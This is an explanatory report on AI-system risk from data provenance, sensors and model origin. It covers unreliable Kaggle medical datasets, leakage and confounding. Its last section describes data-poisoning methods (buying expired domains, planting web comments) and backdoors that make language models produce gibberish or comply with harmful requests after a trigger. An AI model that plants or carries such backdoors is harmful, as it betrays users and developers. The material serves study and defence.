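# Data provenance, redundant sensors and model origin as sources of risk in AI systems

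## The data, sensors and models an AI system depends on

In machine learning, a computer derives the rules of a task from examples, called training data, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Training produces a model, which is a file of numbers, often many millions, that turns a new input into an answer such as "pedestrian, left of centre". An AI system also includes the sensors, the storage, the code that prepares the data and the machinery that acts on the answer. Developers put a lot of effort into the model, but once in service it is one component connected to many others, as *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) points out.

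Some of these systems steer vehicles or guide medical treatment, where a mistake can injure someone. The organisation that runs such a system has usually made few of its parts. Jacksonville, Florida, opened a small autonomous shuttle service in June 2025. The Jacksonville Transportation Authority's *JTA Launches Nation's First Public Transportation Autonomous Vehicle Revenue Service* (2025) lists electric vans from Ford, a driving system from Oxa, and a team of contractors that included the shuttle firm Beep. Each van carried ten cameras, seven radars, four lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser pulses) and satellite positioning, according to the *U2C NAVI Case Study*. An attendant always sat behind the wheel, and the agency has since suspended the service over a budget shortfall, as Wilson reported in *Is America's 'First Autonomous Transit System' Really Dead?* (2026). In Singapore,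 the transport operator ComfortDelGro began offering free public shuttle rides in June 2026 with driving technology from the Chinese firm Pony.ai, according to Xinhua's *Autonomous shuttle trial service launched in Singapore* (2026).

A smaller operator with a similar shuttle and less money might start with a pedestrian detector that anyone can download. Its engineers would adapt the detector to their route and connect it to the vehicle's cameras, lidar and brakes.

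### From street images to the brake

The chain starts with a camera car and a group of annotators, who draw a box around every pedestrian in the recorded images. These boxes are the labels, and the model is trained to reproduce them. The shuttle operator bought or downloaded the images, so it trusts that the boxes are right and that the annotators followed a rule that makes sense for braking. The second assumption is easy to overlook. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) considers a requirement that a system locate every pedestrian within 50 cm of their true position. A person covers many pixels, so somebody has to decide which point of the body counts as that position. The guidance suggests the extremity closest to the roadway. If the labels mark the middle of the body instead, they could be off by much of the 50 cm when someone leans into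 the road, even if the annotators worked carefully. Practitioners in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) reported more basic doubts, such as whether to annotate a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. The operator can find out how its supplier settled such questions only if the dataset comes with data provenance, a documented history of who collected it, when, where and how, and of any later changes.

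Training a detector from scratch takes more images and computing than a small operator has, so the engineers start with a model that somebody else trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, and train it a little further on shuttle images. The operator therefore also relies on data it has never handled. A model can have a provenance record too, covering who trained it, on what data, from which earlier model, and with what later changes. Without that record, inspecting the model file is of limited help. Smith, Martinez and colleagues note in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components* that many design decisions behind a model are difficult to recover from the deployed system alone. The file could also hide a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present in the input.

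On the road, the model receives operational data, meaning data that arrives while the system is in use. A modality is a kind of data, such as camera images, lidar points, text or patient records. A channel is the complete path from a sensor, through the software that interprets its data, to a result. If the camera and lidar channels can each find a pedestrian, the shuttle has redundancy, so one can fail without the whole system failing. Sensor fusion combines their readings into one estimate of the surroundings. The operator trusts that the lenses are clean, that the sensors are properly aligned, and that nobody is spoofing them by feeding them false signals that the system treats as real. It also trusts that no single event, such as heavy fog or a bad software update, will disable both channels together. The risk of such a common-cause failure can make a second channel far less valuable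 than its own failure rate suggests.

The last step is the braking decision. The detector returns a box and a confidence score. Other code compares the score with a threshold, follows the box from frame to frame, predicts where the person is going and commands the brake. Somebody chose that threshold, perhaps for a different vehicle. It may be stored in an ordinary settings file, and Smith and colleagues list changing such a setting among the ways to subvert a system without touching the model. Small errors grow as they pass through these steps. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot approaching a hidden obstacle. The robot loses track of the obstacle's location, predicts a clear path, selects that path, and then has too little time to stop. At 25 mph a shuttle covers about 11 metres a second, so if the detector finds the pedestrian half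 a second late, the shuttle has over five metres less in which to stop.

### Where weaknesses can enter

*On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, contains the best-known security map of this chain. The paper diagrams an operational machine learning system as a set of processes and software components, from model building through deployment to everyday operation, and treats each as a point where a weakness could enter. It distinguishes the algorithm (the mathematical procedure for training), the model object (the file that training produces) and the system (everything in the diagram). For the shuttle, the model object is the downloaded detector, and the system is the van with its sensors, data-processing code and monitoring tools.

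Academic research on attacks has concentrated on model building, where an attacker might manipulate training or test data. The diagram adds risks that are easy to forget, such as an attacker altering the model while the operator is downloading it. The tools that monitor the running system can also have flaws, as can the benchmark data, the fixed examples on which the operator periodically re-tests its model. An attacker who tampers with the benchmark data can make a working model appear to be getting worse, so that the operator spends money retraining it unnecessarily.

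Spring and colleagues also argue that a weakness depends on both a system and its surroundings. Buildings had no airplane-related vulnerabilities before airplanes existed, and stickers on stop signs became a problem for machine learning only with self-driving cars. By the same reasoning, a detector trained to sort holiday photographs acquires new weaknesses when an engineer connects it to a brake, even though the model file is unchanged.

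### Three ways an input can be bad

Data can be wrong by accident. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of the pedestrian annotations in KITTI, a public driving dataset that researchers have used for years, were missing or inaccurate. The same work left as many as 66% of the label errors undetected, and found that correcting a dataset with poor-quality annotations may introduce more errors than it fixes. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) sorts KITTI's errors into missing boxes, misaligned boxes and wrong categories, and notes that whether an error counts as missing or misaligned depends on how much overlap the checker requires.

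Attackers can also alter data deliberately. In data poisoning, they add or change training examples so that the resulting model misbehaves. In spoofing, they feed false signals to live sensors. NSA, CISA and partner agencies (2025), a group of American, Australian, British and New Zealand security bodies, warn that third-party data may be inaccurate through error or malice, and that either kind of inaccuracy can damage later models built on a model trained with that data.

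Data can also be accurate and unaltered but unsuited to the task. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) gives the example of a model with no training data from below-freezing weather, which will not be accurate in the cold. Its formal definition of "AI corruption", though, covers only the deliberate or unintentional manipulation of data, hardware or software. The missing cold-weather data involves no manipulation, so a tester who looked only for corruption in this sense would pass the dataset.

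A dataset can also pass authenticity checks and still be unsuitable for the system that uses it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if a file changes, so matching hashes show that the operator received the bytes the publisher released. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing which key holder vouched for the file, and a provenance record gives the file's history. These checks compare a dataset with its own past, so they cannot establish whether it suits a particular bus route. A good provenance record may help by stating that the camera car drove only in summer, but a person still has to read that line and know that the shuttle runs in January. The NSA, CISA and partner agencies acknowledge a narrower limit of content credentials, which are signed records of a media file's origin and edits. Such metadata cannot by itself show that the content is true. Even accurate content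 may be unsuitable for a particular use.

Data can be accurate and still unsuitable for a particular use, as two ordinary examples show. *PMMA* (2026) observes that public detection datasets sort road users into broad categories such as pedestrians, cyclists and cars, with no separate category for people using mobility aids. Someone with a walking frame is correctly labelled "pedestrian", but an operator whose route passes a hospital cannot use those labels to measure how often its detector misses people with walking frames. The second example is SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency braking system with a published safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) requires the system's data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate, treating relevance and accuracy as separate requirements. One of its relevance rules allows only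 one pedestrian in each sample that contains any. That may be reasonable for SMIRK's declared operating conditions, but the same data, even if fully accurate, would be poorly suited to a shuttle pulling up at a crowded stop.

Data can also become unsuitable through distribution shift, or drift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The National Academies note that dirt building up on a lens or an update to a sensor's software can cause it. The NSA, CISA and partner agencies offer the rule of thumb that gradual change is more likely to be drift and abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. The rule looks weak for a vehicle, because the agencies' own list of causes of drift includes an abrupt one, an upstream change of units from miles to kilometres.

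### Correct models and appropriate models

The same distinction applies to models. A model is correct if the file is authentic and computes what it should, and appropriate if it suits the task and the conditions of use. The shuttle's engineers can check most of a model's correctness at a desk, by verifying the file's signature and confirming that the model gives the published outputs on the published test images. They have to test it on the street, including in the rain and after dark, to find out whether it is appropriate.

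Tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, show how much the two can differ. Researchers drove three 2023 cars at 25 mph towards an adult-sized dummy crossing the road in the dark, and varied its clothing and the street lighting (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The figures are average speed reductions with low beams, so 100% means the car stopped in time.

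| Car | Street lighting | Black clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |
| Subaru Forester | None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
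| | 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| | 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The strips followed the dummy's limbs and joints, much like those on road workers' outfits, and neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed at all. These were production systems, and nothing in the results suggests tampering or a damaged file. The Honda failed even though it had earned the institute's second-best night-time rating, "advanced", in a standard test whose dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS does not know why the two systems struggled. The fault could lie in the sensors, the training data or the code that decides when to brake, and a test of the whole car cannot show which. The Subaru's results do show that the task was possible.

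### What ordinary software testing leaves open

If the shuttle's doors must stay shut above walking pace, a programmer can write a line of code that compares the speed with a limit. A tester who reads that line and tries speeds just below and just above the limit can be fairly confident about how the doors will behave at other speeds. There is no comparable line of code that defines a pedestrian for the braking system. The system learned what pedestrians look like from labelled images, and the agencies' guidance accordingly warns that anyone who can manipulate the data can manipulate the system's logic.

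Testers also cannot safely infer how a system will perform between test points. With the dummy in white, the Honda's average reduction rose from 0% to 95% and then fell to 62% as the researchers added light. Some of that may be variation between runs, but a tester who measured only the darkest and brightest conditions would have badly underestimated the reduction in between.

Conventional tests still catch files that fail to load, images with swapped colours, and programs that run too slowly for the road. Fault injection, in which a tester deliberately adds faults such as a blanked camera, shows how the rest of the system responds. These tests mostly check correctness. To test the model itself, developers usually hold back part of the labelled data and measure performance on it. But the held-back images come from the same streets and annotators as the rest, so if the dataset has no winter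 scenes, the test has none either. Testing on somebody else's dataset is more informative, but the results are harder to interpret. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) points out that such a test mixes two effects, because the second dataset differs in both its scenes and its list of categories. A low score may mean that the detector missed people, or it may partly reflect differences in how the two datasets categorise objects.

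Machine learning does have specifications, such as the 50 cm requirement and SMIRK's data requirements. They are the most promising approach so far, but they describe the data and performance that engineers want, and no programmer can turn them directly into the detector's behaviour. Somebody has to show, with evidence from the actual route, that the data and the trained model meet them. Assessment methods such as the one from Smith and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories exist for that purpose.

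Repairing a trained model also differs from repairing ordinary code. When a tester finds a bug in the door code, a programmer changes the line. Spring and colleagues examine a printed T-shirt pattern that hid its wearer from two person detectors trained on COCO, and conclude that freely downloadable versions of both detectors very probably share the flaw. Researchers could not say which lines of code to change. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* similarly concludes that many weaknesses in generative AI, which produces text and images, come from data, architecture and training objectives, and that developers can patch them only in part. The shuttle operator could work around the T-shirt problem by adding an infrared camera, since a heat pattern that fools such a camera is much harder to make than a printed one. But the operator would first have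 to learn of the problem, and no list shows which vendors use which downloaded models.

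## Training data of unknown or unsuitable origin

A developer who downloads a dataset takes on its faults, and usually cannot ask the people who collected it what those faults are. The resulting model can be unsafe even if nobody tampered with the data. In the best-documented recent case, from medicine, a team of statisticians traced the use of two free datasets in scientific papers and found signs that models trained on them had reached clinics.

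### The stroke and diabetes datasets on Kaggle

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload a dataset for others to train models on. It holds over 550,000 datasets and has 28 million users, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Alexander Gibson, a PhD student at Queensland University of Technology in Australia, was looking there for patient data when he noticed that he could not tell where the datasets came from.

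In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance* (BMC Medicine, 2026), Gibson, White and colleagues examined two datasets, one on stroke and one on diabetes. Both are tables in which each row supposedly describes a patient. The stroke table lists age, blood glucose, body mass index, smoking status and several other facts, along with whether the person had a stroke, recorded as 1 or 0. Researchers use such tables to build clinical prediction models, which estimate how likely a patient is to have or develop a disease.

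The team assessed both datasets on nine items from the *TRIPOD+AI statement*, a checklist for reporting clinical prediction models that Collins, Moons and colleagues published in 2024. Its items include the source of the data, the dates and places of collection, the rules for including patients, and how the outcome was established. Both datasets scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), and came with no information on when, where, why or how the data were collected. A 1 in the stroke column could therefore be based on a brain scan, a doctor's note or a patient's recollection.

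A score of zero shows that the documentation is missing but doesn't prove that somebody invented the patients. The tables themselves give more reason for suspicion, because they held thousands of duplicated patient records and very few missing values, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes*. Real hospital data usually has gaps because patients miss appointments and doctors skip tests. Gibson and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify the authenticity of either dataset and that researchers should not use them.

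If a program generated the rows, a model trained on them learned that program's rules. Suppose the program made strokes more common above the age of 60 and ignored everything else. A model would learn this rule and score well on rows the developer had held back, because the same program produced them, but the score would not measure how well the model predicts strokes in real patients.

Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that built prediction models from the two tables, with first authors from 32 countries. The Medical Republic reported that 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles made practical recommendations. Developers had built eleven of the models into tools for a computer or phone, and two stroke risk calculators were still online after Gibson's study came out. A medical device patent cited one model, and 86 review articles cited the models.

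There was evidence of clinical use for three models. In one article the researchers wrote that a hospital in Indonesia would use their model, in another that their model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and in a third that they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the researchers were describing their own work, and people who misdescribe their data may also misdescribe how their models are used. It is still worrying that they thought the models were ready for use.

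Journals had retracted only seven of the 125 articles by 10 July 2026, according to QUT. Smut Clyde's scathing blog post *Burt! This bloke won’t Kaggle!* (2026) reproduces a June notice in which the editors wrote that the "provenance and validity" of the two datasets "cannot be confirmed" and that they no longer had confidence in the results. According to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*, the stroke table was still available in July and researchers were still training models on it.

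No one yet knows how common such datasets are. Gibson and colleagues picked these two because they were popular and lacked a clear origin, so the pair is not representative of Kaggle datasets in general. Adrian Barnett, the statistician at QUT who supervises Gibson, plans to audit 100 Kaggle datasets to find out whether the team was "just unlucky".

### How reuse made the data look accepted

When Gibson and Barnett raised their concerns on PubPeer, a website for commenting on published papers, one researcher defended his paper by pointing to 25 others built on the same data. He argued that this steady use showed the field accepted the dataset for experiments. Scientific Reports retracted his paper in April because he and his co-authors could not say where the data came from or whether it was accurate. A preprint in July justified using the stroke table by calling it "widely adopted" and citing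 a count of more than 100 articles, taken from the study that had warned against using the data.

All 25 articles used the same downloaded file, so unless one of the teams traced it to a clinic, the number of articles is not evidence of where the data came from. Retraction Watch found articles that credited the stroke data to different origins: clinics in Bangladesh, clinical volunteers, the World Health Organization and health records from the consulting firm McKinsey.

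Later papers also described the table in terms that made its origin seem more reliable. *Separation-like irregularity and sample size optimism in high-discrimination logistic prediction models* calls it "a retrospective cohort", which in medicine means a defined group of real patients whose past records somebody examined. Nothing published with the table supports that description. Review articles then make the data's origin harder to see. *The most efficient machine learning algorithms in stroke prediction* draws on ten articles that used Kaggle data and only three that used electronic health records. A doctor who reads a review sees a list of published models, and would have to open each paper and then each dataset to find the problem. Barnett calls this "a kind of laundering effect".

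Kaggle replied that it relies on its users to describe where data came from. A spokesperson called synthetic data "entirely legitimate" on the site and said that these datasets broke no rules and were meant for benchmarking and development, not as primary evidence for medical research. This defence has some merit, because a table of invented patients is fine for teaching a student to write code, and some researchers do keep to such uses. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that the researchers cannot confirm whether their 1,000 records came from real patients, and it treats the data only as a benchmark for comparing methods. But people who download a dataset can keep to its intended use only if its page states that use clearly, and Kaggle told Gibson that it was still working on better ways to highlight synthetic data.

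Repositories can do more. *Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports that the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada employs full-time staff to validate new data before uploading it. That would be expensive for a site with half a million datasets, but requiring uploaders to fill in a few fields on origin, or mark them "unknown", would cost much less.

Real, widely used data can also be unsuited to the task. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviews 169 studies of AI for kidney disease. Sixty of them used the same public dataset of 400 cases or a copy of it, and ten used other public benchmarks. All 70 models detected or classified existing disease rather than predicting future disease. A hospital that wanted early warning could choose any of them for its high score and get a model built for a different task.

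### Duplicates on both sides of the split

A model's score on held-back data, often a fifth of the total, is meaningful only if those records are new to the model. If the same patient appears in both the training and the test data, the model can rely on memorized details, a problem machine learning researchers call leakage.

Suppose a table has 1,000 rows but only 500 patients, because somebody pasted every row in twice. A developer shuffles the rows, trains a model on 800 and tests it on the other 200. Each test row has an 80% chance that its copy is in the training data, so about 160 of the 200 have a copy there. Assume the model gets all 160 right because it has memorized their copies, and that it gets 70% of new patients right. It then also gets 28 of the other 40 test rows right, for a total of 188 out of 200, or 94%. The developer would expect the same accuracy in a clinic, but every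 patient there is new, so the model would be right only 70% of the time.

More generally, if a share *d* of the test rows has a copy in the training data, and the model's accuracy on new patients is *a*, the reported accuracy is

*d* + (1 − *d*) × *a*

When *d* is 10%, the score in the example rises only from 70% to 73%, so a few duplicates do little harm. Three copies of every patient's record raise *d* to about 96% and the score to nearly 99%. These figures are upper limits because most models do not memorize every training row.

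Developers can also introduce duplicates into a table that had none. Only 4.87% of the people in the Kaggle stroke table had a stroke, and developers often correct such an imbalance by copying the rare cases until the two groups are equal in size. A developer who does this before splitting the data puts the same stroke patients in both the training and test sets.

Image collections have a similar problem, since developers enlarge them by rotating, flipping or recolouring the originals. LC25000, a public set of microscope images of tissue, was made this way from far fewer originals. *An explainable dual-branch transformer–ConvNeXt framework for robust lung histopathology classification* reports splitting the altered images at random, and cautions that versions of one original may be in both the training and the test data. It says the same caution applies to other published accuracy figures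 for the dataset. If every original had ten versions, a random 80/20 split would put at least one other version in the training data for all but about one in two million test images.

The first check for leakage between training and test data is to search for identical rows or files, which takes minutes. Software that measures similarity can then find near-identical ones. A better check is to split the data by patient instead of by row, so that all of a person's data is in either the training set or the test set, and then train and test again. If the score drops sharply, leakage is a likely reason.

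Both checks have gaps. A search for duplicate files misses two X-rays of the same person taken on different days, because the files differ. *Code-Free AutoML for Binary Classification of Fractured and Non-fractured Bone Radiographs* reports removing duplicate files from a public collection that had no patient identifiers, and it calls the possible patient overlap "a fundamental threat" to its own results. LC25000 likewise comes without a list showing which image came from which original. In a table with few columns and rounded values, two different people can have identical rows, so a tester who deletes one as a duplicate removes a real patient. If the whole table is invented, the score from even a perfect split reflects only performance on invented data.

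Street images also need to be split carefully between training and test data. A camera car records many frames a second, so a random split puts almost the same view of the same pedestrian in both sets. The shuttle's engineers would have to keep all the frames from a journey in one set, and preferably all the frames from a street, since a second drive down the same road shows the same buildings and parked cars.

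### Learning the source instead of the condition

Training rewards a model for finding any difference between the groups in its data, and the easiest one to find may have nothing to do with the disease it is meant to detect. Suppose hospital A supplies 500 chest X-rays, 450 of them from pneumonia patients, and hospital B supplies 500, only 50 of them from pneumonia patients. A model that recognises A's scanner and answers "pneumonia" for every image from A and "healthy" for the rest is right 900 times out of 1,000 without having learned anything about lungs. A random split keeps the same pattern in the test data, so the model would score about 90% there too. If it were used only at hospital B, it would miss every case of pneumonia. Statisticians call this confounding, and here the confounder is the source of the image.

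John Zech and colleagues measured the effect in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (2018). They pooled X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% showed pneumonia, with X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about a third did. They scored the model by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The model reached 0.931 on held-back images from the same two sources and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking the pooled patients by hospital alone gave 0.861. A separate model identified which of the two sources an image came from with more than 99.9% accuracy.

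The most convincing evidence in that work is an experiment that varied only the pneumonia rate at each source. When both sources had the same rate, the model did about as well on data from Indiana as on data from the sources it was trained on. When one source had ten times the rate of the other, the model did better on data from those sources and worse on data from Indiana. This makes it hard to attribute the whole drop to ordinary differences between hospitals.

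Too few researchers had learned this lesson by the time of the pandemic. *Creating strong predictive models in oncology* counts over 1,000 papers on predicting COVID-19 from chest X-rays with deep learning. In 2021, Michael Roberts, Derek Driggs and colleagues reviewed 415 studies of this kind. Only 62 passed two standard quality checklists, and none of those had produced a model fit for deployment, IEEE Spectrum reported. Sixteen of the 62 had used images of children's lungs as the healthy examples and images of adults as the COVID-19 examples, so their models could score well by telling children from adults. Another review, covering 232 algorithms for diagnosing patients or predicting how ill they would become, found none fit for clinical use and only two promising enough for further testing, according to MIT Technology Review (2021).

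As of 2026, researchers describe the problem more openly, but public datasets often still lack the information needed to rule it out. *Code-Free AutoML* reports that its images of fractured and unfractured bones may have differed in body part, cropping, borders or image quality, and that it could not rule out that the model had learned those differences. Other researchers are building tools to search for such patterns before training. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Unberath, a specialist in AI for medicine, explains why this matters: "we have zero control over what the model uses to make the prediction."

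A tester can start with the calculation from Zech's team, which measures how well the source alone predicts the label. In the example with two hospitals, the result is 90%, so a model that scores 91% adds almost nothing. The tester can then train a small model to predict the hospital from the image. If it fails, the main model probably cannot use the hospital as a shortcut either. If it succeeds, the shortcut is available, though this does not prove that the main model uses it. The strongest check is to leave one hospital out of training and test on it.

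All of these need a column that gives the source of each record, which the Kaggle tables lack. They also need both sick and healthy people from each source. If every healthy image shows a child and every sick image shows an adult, no calculation on that data can separate age from disease, and the developer has to collect more. Leaving out a hospital for testing can also make a model look more reliable than it is if the hospitals share a habit. Many hospitals X-ray their sickest patients in bed with a portable machine, so a model that recognises portable machines would do well at all of them but fail in a clinic with only one kind of scanner.

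### Wrong labels

In November 2026 two publishers were investigating studies that claimed to predict blood type from fingerprints. More than a dozen papers since 2023 had reported high accuracy using fingerprint collections from Kaggle. Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026) reports that the images appear to come from a single older collection, which contains no blood types. If so, somebody added the labels later without using blood tests.

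The high accuracy then needs explaining, because no model should be able to predict made-up labels for new people. Leakage could explain it if copies of the same fingerprint, with the same invented label, ended up in both the training and test sets. Or whoever sorted the images into blood groups may have left some visible pattern. Either way, a tester should treat an excellent score on a medically surprising task as a reason to check the data.

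Labels can also be guesses. A retired engineer collected photographs of children from websites related to autism, labeled half of them "autistic" and uploaded them to Kaggle. Nobody had confirmed a diagnosis, and the children's families had not consented. Dominy reports that over 90 published papers had used the images by December 2025. The collection stayed in use after its removal because other people had uploaded copies, one of which had grown from 2,940 images to 3,374, according to Smut Clyde.

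A third collection supposedly showed the faces of 1,024 stroke patients. It included several pictures of Sylvester Stallone and George Clooney, and many of people with Bell's palsy, a weakness of the facial nerve that, like a stroke, makes one side of the face droop. In June 2026, Scientific Reports retracted a paper describing a model trained on the collection to detect strokes in real time. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but Kaggle removed it only months later, after a dental journal complained that four of the photographs infringed its copyright.

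Bell's palsy also shows why wrong labels in the test data are harmful. If the training and test data both label Bell's palsy as stroke, a model that makes the same mistake is scored as correct. A model that told the two conditions apart would score lower, so a developer who chose by test score would pick the worse model.

Random labeling errors can make an accurate model look poor, especially when the condition is rare. In a test set of 1,000 people, 20 of whom are sick, annotators might wrongly mark 1% of the healthy people as sick. That adds about 10 false cases, so the test set lists about 30 sick people. A perfect model would find only the 20 real cases and appear to miss a third of the patients, even though only about 1% of all the labels are wrong.

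Testers can check the labels directly by having independent experts relabel a random sample of records from better evidence than the first annotators had, which for stroke would mean brain scans. If the experts relabel 300 records and find no mistakes, the tester can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. As the example with 20 patients shows, even 1% can be too much for a rare condition, so the tester should sample the sick group separately. The check misses errors that the experts share with the annotators, and it cannot be done if the better evidence no longer exists. The documentation for the collection in *Code-Free AutoML* states that a consultant surgeon verified which bones were fractured, but gives too little detail about how.

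Software can check labels with less effort by listing the records where a trained model's prediction differs strongly from the label. This works best for isolated mistakes. It tends to miss mistakes that annotators made consistently, because the model learns to reproduce them. It can also miss many ordinary errors, as it did with the pedestrian boxes in KITTI.

Researchers found the problems with the fingerprint and stroke photographs by looking up the original fingerprint collection and running the faces through a reverse image search. This was quicker than either method above would have been. A tester with no medical training can do both checks in an afternoon if the images came from a public source.

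## Training data altered on purpose

A reverse image search exposed the stroke photographs because nobody had disguised them. Someone who poisons a dataset has good reason to disguise the altered examples, and also wants the finished model to pass its tests. The usual goal is a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. Attackers may also want to make a model worse in general, or to bias its answers towards one company's products.

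### Who can write to the data

An attacker can alter training data without breaking into a developer's computers if the developer collects the data from places where anyone can write. For years, researchers assumed that attackers could alter training data and studied what they could do with that access. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) tested that assumption in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* and found that an outsider could cheaply get altered examples into a large dataset.

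"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" examines ten image collections that are published as lists of web addresses with captions or names, leaving each user to download the pictures. Users may download them years after the list was made, and if a domain name on the list has expired by then, anyone can buy it and put a different picture under the old caption. In August 2022, $1,000 would have bought control of at least 0.02% to 0.79% of the images, depending on the collection. For LAION-400M, $60 would have bought control of 0.01%, or roughly 40,000 pictures.

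Text collections have a similar gap. Many include copies of Wikipedia, where volunteers undo most vandalism within minutes. But the copies are snapshots, so a false edit that is live when the copy is made stays in it even after a volunteer corrects the article.

Attackers can poison training data more widely through reader comments. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many comments posted by an attacker would end up in training data. Of 181,857 archived web pages, 3.4% had comments. In simulated tests, 71.9% of inserted comments remained after the page was converted to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the language and quality filters of one public dataset. Multiplying these rates gives a success rate of 0.13% per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the dataset would have to try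 about 190,000 pages. A program could do this with little work. The true rate could be lower, since the team posted nothing on live websites and could not measure how well those sites block automated comments.

In 2023 Carlini's team knew of no real attack on a dataset of this kind. There is now some evidence of crude but deliberate pollution. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages used in many training datasets, for the output of tools that opponents of AI use against data-collecting programs. They found 564 distinct documents from the first half of 2026. Only 14 came from Poison Fountain, a service that supplies text and code with deliberate errors. Most of the rest came from a trap that keeps collecting programs busy with endless meaningless pages. These numbers are small and scattered errors are not a backdoor,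 but deliberately false text has reached the archive, so the access problem is no longer hypothetical.

### How a few examples plant a behaviour

During training, a computer compares the model's output for each example with the desired output and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the difference. If a few hundred examples pair an odd phrase with an odd response, and the phrase appears nowhere else in the dataset, no other example directly counteracts those adjustments. A false statement about a common subject is harder to plant. A few hundred documents placing Paris in Spain, for example, would compete with a vast number placing it in France.

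Ordinary test scores stay normal because the test data do not contain the trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) compared a poisoned language model with the original on eight standard benchmarks, and their scores differed by at most one percentage point on each. Guessing the trigger is also impractical. If it could be any three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, a tester would have 125 trillion candidates to try.

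### About 250 documents at every size

In earlier experiments, researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, often 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under this assumption the attacker has to alter more documents as models grow, which should make poisoning harder. Souly's team tested whether the share or the number of documents matters.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and learned from 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team ran every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The team counted an attack as successful if perplexity,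 a score that rises as text becomes harder to predict, increased by more than 50.

With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training tokens.

"Near-constant" is a fair description of the threshold, but the experiment does not show that it is exactly constant. The team tried only three amounts, so the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and could have doubled from the smallest model to the largest without being detected. Even a doubling would be far less than the twentyfold increase expected if the threshold were a fixed share of the training data.

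They tested more amounts of data in their experiments on fine-tuning, the later and shorter training that adapts a finished model to a task. They planted a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, and raised the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. The formulas they fitted to these results imply that a hundredfold increase in clean data raises the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs by only a handful.

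Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors, but at very different speeds. More clean pretraining slowly lowered the success rate of a trigger that made a model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Clean fine-tuning cut the success rate of the harmful-request backdoor to nearly zero, but only after about 100,000 examples. Direct correction was much faster. About 100 examples of German questions with English answers cut the success rate of a language-switching trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, to below 30%. However, those examples targeted the behaviour that the researchers had planted. A developer who does not know what an attacker planted has to rely on general safety training, which may not cover it.

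The pretraining result also concerns simple and fairly harmless behaviours, such as producing gibberish, which is easy to notice. The models did not go through the full training that turns a language model into a product. The figure of 250 does not apply to a pedestrian detector, which learns from images and from far fewer examples.

### Share and number

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, took up a different question, namely how much worse a model becomes at predicting ordinary text as the poisoned share of its data grows. They trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and found that the relative rise in perplexity, Δ, roughly follows a power law:

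Δ ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

Here *ε* is the poisoned share, *C* is a constant, and the exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage falls as the share shrinks. If *a* is 2, reducing the poisoned share to a tenth reduces the damage to a hundredth.

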